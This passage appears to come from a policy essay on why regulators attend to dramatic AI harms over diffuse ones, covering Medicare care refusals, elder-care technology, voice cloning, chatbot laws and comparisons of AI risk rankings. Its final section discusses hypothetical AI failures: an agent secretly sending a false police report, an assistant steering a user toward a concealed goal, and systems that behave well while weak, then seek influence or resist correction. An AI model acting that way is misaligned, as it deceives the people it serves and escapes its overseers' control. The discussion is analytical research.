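appealed: 120 × 0.18 ≈ 22

reversed on appeal: 22 × 0.95 ≈ 21

never appealed: 120 − 22 = 98

If the 98 refusals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 93 patients in every 1,000 lost care they were entitled to. That is probably too high, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But even if only one in five was wrong, about 20 patients lost care, nearly as many as won on appeal. A reversal also doesn't prove that the refusal was a mistake. KFF points out that insurers may reverse a refusal because a case that goes to an independent reviewer can hurt their quality ratings.

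Insurers refused 40% of requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. Some of these residents may have been able to get enough care where they were, and the inspector general recommends finding out whether they could. naviHealth handled half of all the requests and refused 14% of them, a higher rate than other contractors or the insurers' own staff, and patients who appealed its refusals won 97% of the time. UnitedHealth Group says coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization in May 2023, so these figures aren't evidence about that tool.

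### Medicare's rules since 2024

Medicare had begun to act before the algorithm became a scandal. In April 2022, the inspector general reported that 13% of the prior authorization requests that insurers refused had met Medicare's own criteria. That December, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, proposed stricter rules, three months before the news site STAT published its first investigation of nH Predict. Under the final rules, which took effect in January 2024, insurers must generally follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare, and a clinician with relevant expertise must review any refusal on medical grounds. Guidance from February 2024 allows insurers to use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but not to end coverage based on that prediction alone.

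So a regulator responded to a diffuse harm to older people because somebody had measured it, without waiting for a famous victim. It is less clear how well the response worked, since the appeal figures above come from June 2024, five months after the rules took effect. CMS proposed further safeguards on insurers' use of AI in November 2024 but left them out of the final version in April 2025. It is also testing AI for prior authorization in traditional Medicare, which has rarely required it.

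### Arkansas

Patients have already won one case over an algorithm that allocated care. Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care the state would give older and disabled people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. That January, the state switched to a formula. Nurses still asked the assessment questions, but a program sorted people into groups based on their answers, and each person received the number of hours fixed for their group.

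Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, and her nurse could not explain why. Kevin De Liban and other legal aid lawyers sued the state on behalf of several people with severe disabilities, including the lead plaintiff, Bradley Ledgerwood, who also has cerebral palsy. The case revealed errors in the program, including one in how it handled cerebral palsy that had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. In 2018 a state judge barred the formula because officials had adopted it without properly notifying the public. The state replaced it with a different assessment, which also cut some people's care.

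The Arkansas plaintiffs could show how many hours of care they received before and after the formula was introduced, so they did not have to prove how many hours anyone needed. English pupils in 2020 could similarly compare their grades with their teachers' estimates. A patient in rehabilitation for the first time has no earlier allowance to compare. The best-known Arkansas plaintiffs were also younger than most people in elder care, and they lived at home with the consequences of the cut for years, which gave them time and reason to sue.

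### Sensors, cameras and robot companions

Care homes and families buy monitoring systems mainly to prevent falls, but the trials have been disappointing. Ronald Shorr and colleagues randomly assigned 16 units of an American hospital, with more than 27,000 patients, either to promote bed and chair alarms or to continue as usual. Staff in the alarm group used far more alarms, but their patients fell just as often. Opinder Sahota and colleagues tested similar sensors in a British trial of 1,839 patients and also found no reduction in falls. An alarm goes off when a person is already getting up, so a nurse in another room may arrive too late.

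Newer systems use AI to recognise a fall on camera, which at least brings help sooner, and staff can watch the recording to see what the person tripped on. Manufacturers report large drops in falls, but most of their evidence compares the same homes before and after installation. A home is most likely to buy such a system after an unusually bad few months, so the number of falls would probably have gone down anyway.

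A British trial of 2,600 people with care needs found that sensors and alarms in their homes did not significantly reduce hospital admissions over a year. A related study of some of the same participants found slight benefits for their wellbeing. The equipment was basic and dated from before 2012, so the results are little evidence of what a current system could do.

The evidence on robot companions is more encouraging, though it doesn't show that the robotic functions are necessary. Wendy Moyle and colleagues ran the largest trial of Paro, a robotic baby seal that responds to touch and sound, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some spent 15 minutes with Paro three times a week, some had the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and the rest had their usual care. Residents with the working robot gave it more attention and seemed happier and somewhat less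 agitated than those with usual care. On most measures the working robot did little better than the switched-off version, which a later analysis found to be slightly better value for money. A smaller New Zealand trial with 40 residents found that Paro reduced loneliness over 12 weeks.

Claims about talking robots are harder to assess. New York State gave hundreds of older people a tabletop companion called ElliQ and in 2023 announced a 95% reduction in loneliness. That figure relied on what users said about the device, with no comparison group. Human company would be a useful benchmark. In a 2021 trial by Maninder Kahlon and colleagues, 240 people who received meals at home were split into two groups, and one got regular phone calls from briefly trained young volunteers. After four weeks, the people who got calls were less lonely than those who didn't. Such calls are cheap, and few studies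 have compared them directly with a robot.

Critics worry that machines will replace the human contact that care-home residents still have. In Japan, however, Karen Eggleston and colleagues found that nursing homes that adopted robots employed more care workers. The anthropologist James Wright, who spent months in a Japanese care home that was trying out several robots, saw staff take time to set them up, supervise them and put them away. Neither finding rules out a gradual loss of contact in homes that buy robots to save money.

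The loss of privacy is more certain, because a camera in a bedroom records someone washing and dressing. Clara Berridge and Terrie Fox Wetle interviewed older women and their adult children about home monitoring, and found that the children tended to be more enthusiastic about it and confident that they could persuade their mothers to accept it.

Few governments have made rules specifically for these products. That isn't obviously neglect, since nobody has shown that a robot seal does much harm. American legislators have paid more attention to cameras as a way of catching abuse by staff. Ohio's Esther's Law, in force since 2022, lets nursing-home residents or their representatives put a camera in the room. It is named after Esther Piskor, whose son hid a camera that recorded staff mistreating her. Her case shows that harm to an older person in an institution can lead to a law, though her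 son first had to make that harm visible.

### Cloned voices

In the "grandparent scam", a caller pretends to be a relative who has been arrested or hurt and needs money at once. Software can now imitate a person's voice from a few seconds of recorded speech, such as a clip from a social media video. In March 2023 the Federal Trade Commission warned that scammers were using cloned voices.

Americans aged 60 and over reported about $4.9 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre for 2024, up 43% in a year. Investment fraud was the largest part. In 2023 the FBI recorded only about 200 grandparent scams against people over 60, with losses of a little over $2 million, less than a tenth of 1% of the age group's total. Many victims never report a fraud, and few could say whether the voice on the phone was cloned or imitated by a person. The Federal Trade Commission estimates that older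 Americans lost between $7.1 billion and $61.5 billion to fraud in 2023, including unreported losses. Even so, the cloned voice of a grandchild is probably a vivid but unrepresentative example of fraud against older people, most of which is more mundane.

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in a cloned version of President Biden's voice, urging them to save their vote for November. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls, so callers who use them now generally need the recipient's prior consent. The ruling came 18 days after the call and almost a year after the warning about families.

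The fake Biden call did little harm. Biden easily won the primary as a write-in candidate, and the call is very unlikely to have changed the result. A president's voice and an imminent election surely helped speed up the FCC's response, but the agency had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls the previous November and needed only to interpret an existing law. It also cited the extortion of vulnerable relatives as a reason for acting, so its response to the political scandal gave older people some protection too.

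Older people may not gain much from a rule requiring consent for voice cloning, because a man who impersonates someone's grandson to steal $9,000 is already committing a crime and won't be deterred by it. Requiring the companies that sell voice cloning to check that the speaker has agreed would probably do more. In 2025 the American testing organisation Consumer Reports examined six of these products and found that four had no technical means of checking for consent. By then, federal agencies had mostly offered warnings, a prize for inventors of detection tools and a proposed rule against impersonating individuals.

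Britain shows that a government can act on fraud without a scandal about AI. Since October 2024, its banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most victims tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, with stronger protection for vulnerable customers. The rule applies whether or not the scammer cloned a voice. Banks had already published figures on these losses for years.

### Two reports about Meta

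On 14 August 2025 Reuters published two stories by Jeff Horwitz about Meta's chatbots. One was about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey whose mind had been impaired since a stroke, and who had exchanged romantic messages with a chatbot called "Big sis Billie". It repeatedly told him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. In March he hurried out after dark to catch a train, fell and injured his head and neck. He died three days later. In the other story, Horwitz reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the guidelines were genuine and said it had removed those passages.

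The second story drove the official response. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the next day, and his letter to Meta was about children. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about protecting children. In September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to answer questions about children and teenagers, though by then Adam Raine's parents had also sued. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, cited Wongbandue's death when she called for every state to make chatbots disclose that they are not human, but no comparable investigation into confused older users followed.

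This is close to a natural experiment, and the result is evidence against the idea that officials respond to identifiable victims. They responded less to the story with a name, a photograph, a grieving family and a chat log than to a story about a document that mentioned no particular child. Drama, in the sense of a distinct event with a victim, can't explain that, but salience might, because people can picture a chatbot flirting with a child without being told about a case. The theory that legislators favour groups with a sympathetic public image explains it at least as well.

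There were also legitimate reasons to respond to the guidelines first. They were written proof of what Meta permitted, while its lawyers could argue that Wongbandue died because he fell. The guidelines also potentially affected millions of children. Finally, a rule against sexual conversations with children restricts nobody else, but companies could identify confused adults only by monitoring everyone. That last reason doesn't apply to the chatbot's claim to be real, because Meta could have forbidden such claims for all users.

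### Why older people may be overlooked

Older people have political influence as a group. About three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those aged 18 to 24, and AARP, the main lobby for older people, has some 38 million members. But the people most exposed to these harms tend to be older and sicker than AARP's typical member. AARP also licenses its name to UnitedHealthcare for Medicare plans and earns a large part of its income that way. It says this doesn't affect its policy positions, and it has supported tighter rules on insurers.

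The deaths of elderly patients also prompt fewer questions. An American man of 91 has roughly a one-in-six chance of dying within a year, while for a boy of 14 the chance is well under one in a thousand. Suppose that being refused further rehabilitation raised an elderly patient's risk of dying within a year from 17% to 20%. The chance that the refusal caused any particular death would be 3 ÷ 20, or 15%, far below what a court requires. Few relatives would suspect that the refusal played a part, whereas the parents of a healthy teenager who dies search his phone for an explanation.

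Relatives often decide on an older person's behalf, too. When a daughter installs a camera, she gets peace of mind and her mother loses privacy. If the mother has dementia and objects, staff may treat her objection as a symptom. Parents also decide for their children, but children can describe what happened to them once they grow up.

Care homes control much of the evidence about what goes on inside them. American nursing homes may also ask new residents to give up their right to go to court and use private arbitration instead, although they can't make this a condition of admission. Arbitration seldom produces a public judgment that a journalist or legislator could find.

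### Does existing law already cover it?

Older people may have fewer AI laws because existing protections reduce the need for them. Medicare has rules and an appeals system, fraud is a crime, and inspectors visit nursing homes. These protections apply whether a person or a program did the harm. On this view, children got new chatbot laws because the product was new and existing law left a gap, and legislators were right to leave health insurance to the agency that already oversees it.

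This explains much, including Medicare's early action on denials and the speed of the FCC's ruling. But existing laws are not always effective. The appeals system corrects almost every refusal it reviews, but more than four-fifths of refusals for nursing facilities are never appealed. Existing law can even remove remedies, as the Medicare Act did when it eliminated most of the claims over nH Predict. A 2024 California law requires clinicians rather than algorithms to decide whether care is medically necessary, but federal law largely keeps states from applying such rules to Medicare Advantage.

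Money better explains why the remaining gaps persist. Congress wanted private plans to control Medicare's costs, and some of the care they refuse is unnecessary, so any rule that makes refusals harder will also mean paying for some such treatment. According to the Senate inquiry, CVS, another large insurer, calculated that it had saved more than $660 million in one year by refusing requests for inpatient care. The same financial considerations would apply if humans made every refusal, which suggests that the patients' age and the dullness of the harm only partly explain the gaps.

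Officials have not ignored the refusals either. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit aged care providers, says in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* that it and its partners asked the inspector general for the study because overall figures did not reflect what they were seeing. Its members earn money from admissions, so they had a motive as well as the knowledge to complain on patients' behalf. After the results came out, a Democratic and a Republican senator demanded records from three insurers, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the inspector general's recommendations. It expects to start requiring insurers to report refusals by type of service in 2027, and KFF thinks the data will not be usable for several years.

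## Does attention really depart from the size of the harm?

The Federal Trade Commission questioned chatbot companies within weeks of the Raine lawsuit, but Medicare proposed stricter rules on refusals of care before nH Predict became a scandal. Individual cases can't show which response is typical, because anyone can find cases to suit either view. A fairer test is to rank a long list of harms by size and by the attention they get, then compare the two rankings. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the best-known comparison of this kind, *Unfinished Business*, in 1987.

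### The EPA's comparison

Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, had about 75 of its managers and experts compare 31 problems, including pesticides, radon and global warming. They ranked the problems separately by cancer risk, other health risks, harm to ecosystems, and "welfare effects" such as damage to materials. They did not combine the rankings or say which problems the agency should tackle first.

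Frederick Allen, who had served on this task force, compared its results with opinion polls in an article for *Environmental Risk* (1987), a special issue of the EPA's magazine, EPA Journal. He concluded that the agency's priorities and legal powers were closer to the public's worries than to the experts' estimates. Chemical waste and accidents at chemical plants alarmed the public, but the experts rated them as medium or low risks. The experts were more concerned than the public about indoor air pollution, pesticides, consumer products, chemicals at work and global warming.

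Allen's explanation is close to the claim about salience. The neglected risks mostly came from familiar, diffuse sources, and people could seldom find a "scapegoat" for them. The public's alarm about waste also did not come from living near it. In the polls, 76% called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their health.

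Allen gives no correlation, but his figures allow a rough one. Fourteen of the 15 problems in the polls also appear in the magazine's summary of the experts' rankings. The experts put ten of these in their higher categories for health or ecosystems, and the other four (chemical waste, plant accidents, oil spills and genetic engineering) in the medium or low ones. Pairing each of the ten with each of the four gives 40 pairs. In 29 of them, the public worried more about the problem that the experts considered less serious. On a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to +1 (full agreement), that is

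rank correlation = (11 − 29) ÷ 40 = −0.45

With so few problems, a result this far from zero would occur by chance more than one time in five. The figures rule out close agreement between the public and the experts, but they don't show that the public's views were the reverse of the experts'.

The mismatch is also weaker evidence of misplaced priorities than it looks. The experts estimated the risk that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the EPA was already spending money on it. They also thought hazardous waste posed a very serious risk in certain places, but it ranked low nationally because few people lived near the sites. A regulator might reasonably give those few people extra weight.

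Part of the mismatch arose because other federal agencies were mainly responsible for workplace and consumer product safety, so a low priority at the EPA did not mean the whole government neglected them. Thomas told the magazine that his budget had to meet the specific duties Congress had set. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*, likewise blamed statutory requirements, along with political pressure, bureaucratic habits and poor data. But Congress had passed some of those statutes in response to salient events. The Superfund law followed Love Canal and was still directing money to waste sites seven years later.

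A committee of 39 scientists and other experts later reviewed the exercise for the EPA Science Advisory Board. They supported setting priorities by risk but found the data too poor for a precise ranking. Opponents of regulation also used the report. According to LSU Law, it became a weapon for people who wanted every environmental rule to pass a cost-benefit test. Evidence that a government attends to the wrong harms can support cutting rules on salient harms as easily as adding rules on neglected ones.

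### What AI documents cover and what experts fear

Nobody has done the same exercise for AI, but two projects from 2026 come close. Both use a list of 24 risks that MIT researchers compiled from earlier studies, so their results are easy to compare.

In April, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) measured how much attention AI risks receive in more than 1,000 laws, bills, standards and other documents in AGORA, an archive run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. A language model scored each document from 1 to 3 on how well it covers each risk. "Good" coverage requires clear, specific references and at least several sentences of description, according to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which uses the same scores.

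The second measures expected severity. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and may then change their answers. There were three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). The severity score is the average level, weighted by those percentages:

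severity = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

"Catastrophic" means, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The table shows the five risks that score highest, assuming governments and companies take no new measures.

| Risk | Severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Coverage in the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | Middle 14 |
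| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | Middle 14 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | Middle 14 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | Lowest five |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Middle 14 |

Power centralisation, in which AI concentrates wealth and power in the hands of those who control it, is one of the five risks with the least coverage. The other four are harm to AI systems themselves, failures among interacting AI systems, the devaluation of human work and creativity, and environmental harm. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the risks with the most coverage are security flaws in AI systems, governance failure, lack of robustness (systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions), loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The entry for governance failure is doubtful, because an earlier version of the initiative's website, *AI Governance Map*, carried a warning that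 the language model did not understand the category well enough.

It is tempting to call power centralisation a clear case of neglect, but one such case is about what chance would produce. If coverage had nothing to do with severity, the probability that at least one of the experts' five worst risks fell among the five least covered would be

1 − C(19, 5) ÷ C(24, 5) = 1 − 11,628 ÷ 42,504 ≈ 73%

C(24, 5) is the number of ways to choose five risks from 24, and C(19, 5) is the number of those choices that include none of the experts' five worst.

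None of the experts' five worst risks is among the five most covered, which is more telling. If legislators' attention followed severity closely, several should appear in both groups. But this would also happen 27% of the time by chance, and the two sets of five risks at the extremes don't show how the risks in between are ordered. They are compatible with any rank correlation from about −0.9 to +0.8.

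The well-covered topics are also a problem for the claim about salience. A system that leaks data or fails in an unfamiliar setting has no obvious victim, and a lack of transparency is hard to picture as a harm. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most dramatic of the experts' five items, were not in the most-covered group. If drama alone decided what officials write about, the pattern would be close to the reverse.

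The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that documents concentrate on topics that officials have discussed for longer, or that fit existing legal concepts and technical standards. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, reached a similar conclusion by scoring 21 prominent laws, declarations and company policies against 29 risks, from 0 (no mention) to 3 (provisions with enforcement). The average score was 0.64, with alignment and control of AI systems highest at 1.04 and economic risks lowest at 0.30. Franklin thinks authors write most about risks they already have tools for, such as safety tests and disclosure, while job losses would require labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to act together. This is plausible, but Franklin did not measure the size of the risks, and one person chose and scored the documents, which were limited to those relevant to the most advanced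 AI.

### How far to trust the comparison

Most of the documents in the MIT and CSET mapping are American, federal and only proposed. The mapping counts a bill that dies in committee as much as a law that an agency enforces. The language model also tends to treat governance vocabulary alone as coverage, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative had not finished validating the model's scores.

A more serious problem is that AGORA includes only documents that directly address AI. Competition law already limits concentrations of economic power, and planning and pollution laws apply to data centres, but none of these would count as coverage unless they had been adapted to AI. Power centralisation may therefore be less neglected than it appears, although competition law does little if power shifts from voters or workers to governments rather than between companies.

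The expert ratings have other faults. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than other people, and asked them to rate only risks they knew well. The researchers note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasts do. The top five scores also span only 0.05 points. Moving five percentage points of probability from "severe" to "catastrophic" would raise a score by that much, so their order means little.

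The severity scale also treats very different harms as equal. Either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss is enough for a 5, but US agencies typically value preventing one death at around $13 million, which would make the deaths about 130 times as bad. The scale covers ten kinds of damage, but none of them is loneliness, poorer learning or mental illness, so an expert who wanted to record a slow decline in children's reading would have had to put it under one of those ten.

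Salience may also have influenced the ratings. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may be easier to imagine for attacks than for gradual social changes. When participants could name their three main concerns from the whole list, "overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, came eighth, but it ranked only 20th by severity. The scale may not have captured something that experts considered important, or they may have picked a problem that had been in the news, as newspapers had covered the Raine case widely by the time they answered in late 2025.

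Participants rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but the study did not separate children, older people or the poor from everyone else. It therefore can't show whether harms to vulnerable groups get too little attention for their size.

### Three laws without a disaster

Another way to test the claim is to look for laws on diffuse harm that passed without a famous victim. If drama were necessary, there should be almost none. Besides the early state laws that Jacobson and colleagues traced, there are three well-known examples, and all of them have had trouble since.

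The largest is the part of the EU's AI Act that covers high-risk uses such as sorting job applications and scoring exams. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. According to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, the European Commission proposed changing the timetable on 19 November, and negotiators for the Council and Parliament agreed to a delay on 7 May 2026, after one round of talks failed. Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not comply without detailed technical standards, which the European standards bodies had not finished.

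That was a real difficulty, but the 16-month postponement will have a lasting effect. The high-risk duties generally don't apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the provider later changes the design significantly. Any company that starts selling a hiring tool before December 2027 can use this exemption. As of December 2026, no employer or school had been required to meet the high-risk duties.

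Colorado passed the first broad American law on discrimination by AI in May 2024. It required developers, and organisations that used AI for important decisions about jobs, loans, housing or health care, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Most organisations using such systems would also have had to assess them every year. Governor Jared Polis said he had reservations when he signed it, and urged legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026.

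Legislators first postponed the act to June 2026. In April the AI company xAI sued to block it, and the US Justice Department joined the case. In May legislators replaced the act with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. People will still have the right to learn that a system helped make a decision, to correct wrong data and to ask for a human review. But the new law drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and the yearly assessments, neither of which ever took effect.

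New York City's law on hiring algorithms, which the city council passed in 2021, did take effect. Employers who use certain automated tools to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test them for bias each year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and racial group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

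If a tool picks 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool. The audits also leave out age and disability, so they can't show whether a tool rejects older applicants.

The city twice postponed enforcement, eventually to July 2023, and its rules limited the law to tools that largely determine the outcome. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in early 2024 and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used a tool that the law covers, but outsiders had no way to tell. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had received just two complaints about these tools in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one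 problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

The council passed a law on a diffuse harm without a scandal to prompt it. The city then relied on applicants to report the harm, although they were the people least able to see it. Applicants seldom know that software ranked them, so few complain.

### Passing a law and keeping it

These histories suggest a modified claim, that salience matters more for protecting a law than for passing it. Once a law on diffuse harm passes, companies can calculate what it will cost them, while the people it would protect still don't know that it would protect them. A law passed after a child's death has identifiable defenders, and a legislator who votes to weaken it may have to face the parents.

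| Law | Main harm | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City hiring law, 2021 | Diffuse | In force after delays, rarely enforced |
| EU high-risk duties, 2024 | Diffuse | Postponed before they applied |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | Diffuse | Postponed, then replaced before it applied |
| Illinois ban on discriminatory AI in employment, 2024 | Diffuse | In force on schedule |
| California election deepfake laws, 2024 | Dramatic | Struck down by a federal judge |
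| Federal law on intimate deepfakes, 2025 | Dramatic | In force on schedule |
| California's SB 243 on companion chatbots, 2025 | Dramatic | In force on schedule, then strengthened |

Federal politics offers some support for the modified version. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. The order criticises Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination but exempts child-safety laws from the federal override it proposes. Opponents of regulation evidently thought that attacking child-safety laws would be harder, or not worth it.

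But these seven laws are well-known examples, not a random sample, and one on each side breaks the pattern. Despite public alarm about fake videos of politicians, a judge found that one of California's election laws violated the right to free speech and that federal law overrode the other. The chatbot laws are also new. Legislators replaced Colorado's act after two years, while most of Adam's Law has not yet taken effect. Companies may seek changes once they have to check ages and pay auditors.

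Comparing survival with passage is harder still, because it requires data on the failed bills, which Jacobson and colleagues did not sort by type of harm. If bills on diffuse harm are also less likely to pass, salience may matter at least as much for passage as for survival. The three laws show only that some bills on diffuse harm can pass without a disaster.

### Neglected catastrophes

In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that regulators also neglect enormous harms that have never happened. He uses "black swan" for a rare event with extreme effects that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards, such as the 2008 financial crisis. An AI system shutting down essential infrastructure would be another example. In his view, proposals such as the draft AI Act dealt mainly with immediate risks like bias and loss of privacy, and left large gaps on general-purpose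 systems, deliberate misuse and damage to political institutions.

Kolt gives several reasons. People, including legislators, tend to overlook unlikely events, and conventional risk analysis encourages officials to dismiss anything they can't quantify. Large failures may also arise from interactions among many systems and organisations, so no single product looks dangerous. AI companies have little reason to reduce these risks themselves, because most of the harm would fall on others and competitors could overtake any company that slowed down.

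This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who think imagined disasters get too much attention. But Kolt's neglected harms include very gradual ones, such as chatbots that subtly change a society's values or make politics more polarised. Legislators have no past case to point to for these harms, just as they have none for a sudden failure of the power grid. On that reading, precedent attracts attention more than speed or size does, which would also explain why privacy and security get so much attention in the governance documents.

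Later laws have weakened Kolt's case. The final AI Act includes duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025. California passed a law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI that September, and New York followed in December. None of these laws followed an AI catastrophe. Both state laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which is fairly mild given the size of the harms that worry Kolt. Franklin also found that the AI company Anthropic's voluntary policy covered alignment risks more fully than the AI Act did, scoring 2.3 against 1.3. Legislators have begun to address unprecedented catastrophes, but they still leave much of the detail to the companies.

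### Other reasons for regulators' priorities

Industry lobbying partly explains what happened in Europe and Colorado, where companies openly asked for delays and got them. It less clearly explains why diffuse harms fare worse, because technology companies lobbied over the chatbot bills too. The number of opponents may matter more. Colorado's act imposed duties on banks, hospitals and employers as well as AI developers, whereas SB 243 mainly affected chatbot companies. Diffuse harms often come from tools that many organisations use, so laws against them tend to face more opponents.

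Some rules are also easier to write and follow than others. An official can check whether a chatbot sends sexual messages to a child, but deciding whether an employer took "reasonable care" against discrimination requires choosing a measure of fairness and collecting data on applicants. The EU's first bans on AI practices, including social scoring, took effect on schedule in February 2025, though no famous victim had prompted them. This supports ease of drafting over salience as an explanation. So does the better record of the Illinois employment law, which extended a civil rights statute. The state already had an agency to enforce that statute and decades of experience applying it.

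Clear jurisdiction helps for the same reason, as it did when Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika. It may also explain why privacy and security get so much coverage, since many governments have agencies for both but hardly any have one for loneliness or the effect of chatbots on learning. But jurisdiction and ease of drafting partly reflect salience, because past scandals helped create some of the agencies and laws that now make a harm easy to regulate.

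Regulators can also have good reasons to put extreme or irreversible harms first. Suppose that one AI system causes 100 units of harm every year, and another has a 1% chance each year of causing 10,000 units. The expected harm is the same:

steady harm: 100 a year

possible catastrophe: 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 a year

If a regulator studies the steady harm for three years before acting, 300 units of harm occur in the meantime, but the evidence improves. If only a catastrophe would provide convincing evidence about the second system, waiting for that evidence means all 10,000 units of harm occur. It therefore makes sense to act on the second system sooner, even though the two are equally harmful on average.

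This argument justifies precautions against catastrophes that have never happened. It gives less support to prioritising rare deaths over common losses that do more harm in total, because delay allows both to continue. It also doesn't always favour sudden harms over slow ones. A child who falls far behind in reading may never catch up, and a group that uses AI to gain lasting control of a government could prevent anyone from reversing it. If regulators prioritised irreversible harms, power centralisation should be near the top of their list, but at most four of the 24 risks get less attention in the documents.

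## Slow and hidden alignment failures, and whether present rules would catch them

An *alignment failure* happens when an AI system pursues or favours something other than what its developers or users intend. Regulators would probably respond to a shocking failure much as they have to other dramatic harms. But a failure can also be slow, with damage that builds up over many uses, or hidden, because the behaviour looks acceptable or nobody observes it.

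A chatbot that praises every user's poetry may take hundreds of replies to persuade someone to give up their job for poetry, but anyone can see the flattery in a single reply. An AI agent might instead fail in a single hidden act, such as sending the police a false report while nobody is watching. Li and colleagues describe a hypothetical failure that is both slow and hidden. An assistant's agreeable replies encourage someone to confide more and more about a personal conflict, and the system later uses those confidences to steer the person towards a concealed goal. Many of the replies would look fine to a reviewer who read them one at a time.

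Closer observation would catch the false report. It would help much less with the flattery, which everyone can already see, because the hard part is finding out whether the flattery hurts anyone.

### Theories of gradual failure

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human preferences, gave an early account of slow failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure over a short time. A police force can cut reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them, and a powerful AI system that searches through many strategies will also find ones that improve the measure without achieving the goal. People would correct the measures for a while, until the systems became too complex for them to understand. Meanwhile, many people would be getting richer, so well-informed observers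 would disagree about whether anything was wrong.

In the second half of the essay, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. They behave well while they are weak because that is how they gain influence, and then many fail together during a war or some other crisis. Christiano adds that a society that is good at fixing small failures may not be warned by a medium-sized failure before it faces one it can't recover from. That would be a serious problem if governments mostly act after focusing events.

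Carl Shulman, another researcher, raised the best objection in the comments on Christiano's essay. He thought the slow stage would be unstable, because people would either use fairly well-aligned AI to undo the manipulation or, if they had lost the power to do that, soon lose control altogether. Christiano accepted that a takeover might follow within about a year. But he later said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people might be unable to reverse course once they had delegated most of the world's work to AI, because the systems doing that work would oppose the change. If the slow stage lasts only about a year, it matters mainly as the last chance to act, and a regulator who needs several years of data would miss it.

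*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any individual AI system misbehaving. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour and about 70% is consumer spending, so companies have to hire people and sell them what they want. If AI did the work more cheaply, companies would need people less, and a state that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Losses of influence in one area would spread to others, since companies that grew rich from AI could lobby for laws that favoured its wider use. People might live well for years while their influence shrank, and could eventually lose the power to secure even basic necessities.

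The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people would fight back. Jedlička points out that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out the strikes, protests and political movements that have changed the course of earlier technologies. Fear of advanced AI might cause upheaval before the technology arrives. This is a strong argument against a smooth decline, but people have to notice a harm to resist it. Twelve American states passed laws on companion chatbots after teenagers died, whereas the Turkish pupils who learned less with a chatbot didn't realize it. Resistance might therefore come late, or concentrate on the most visible uses of AI.

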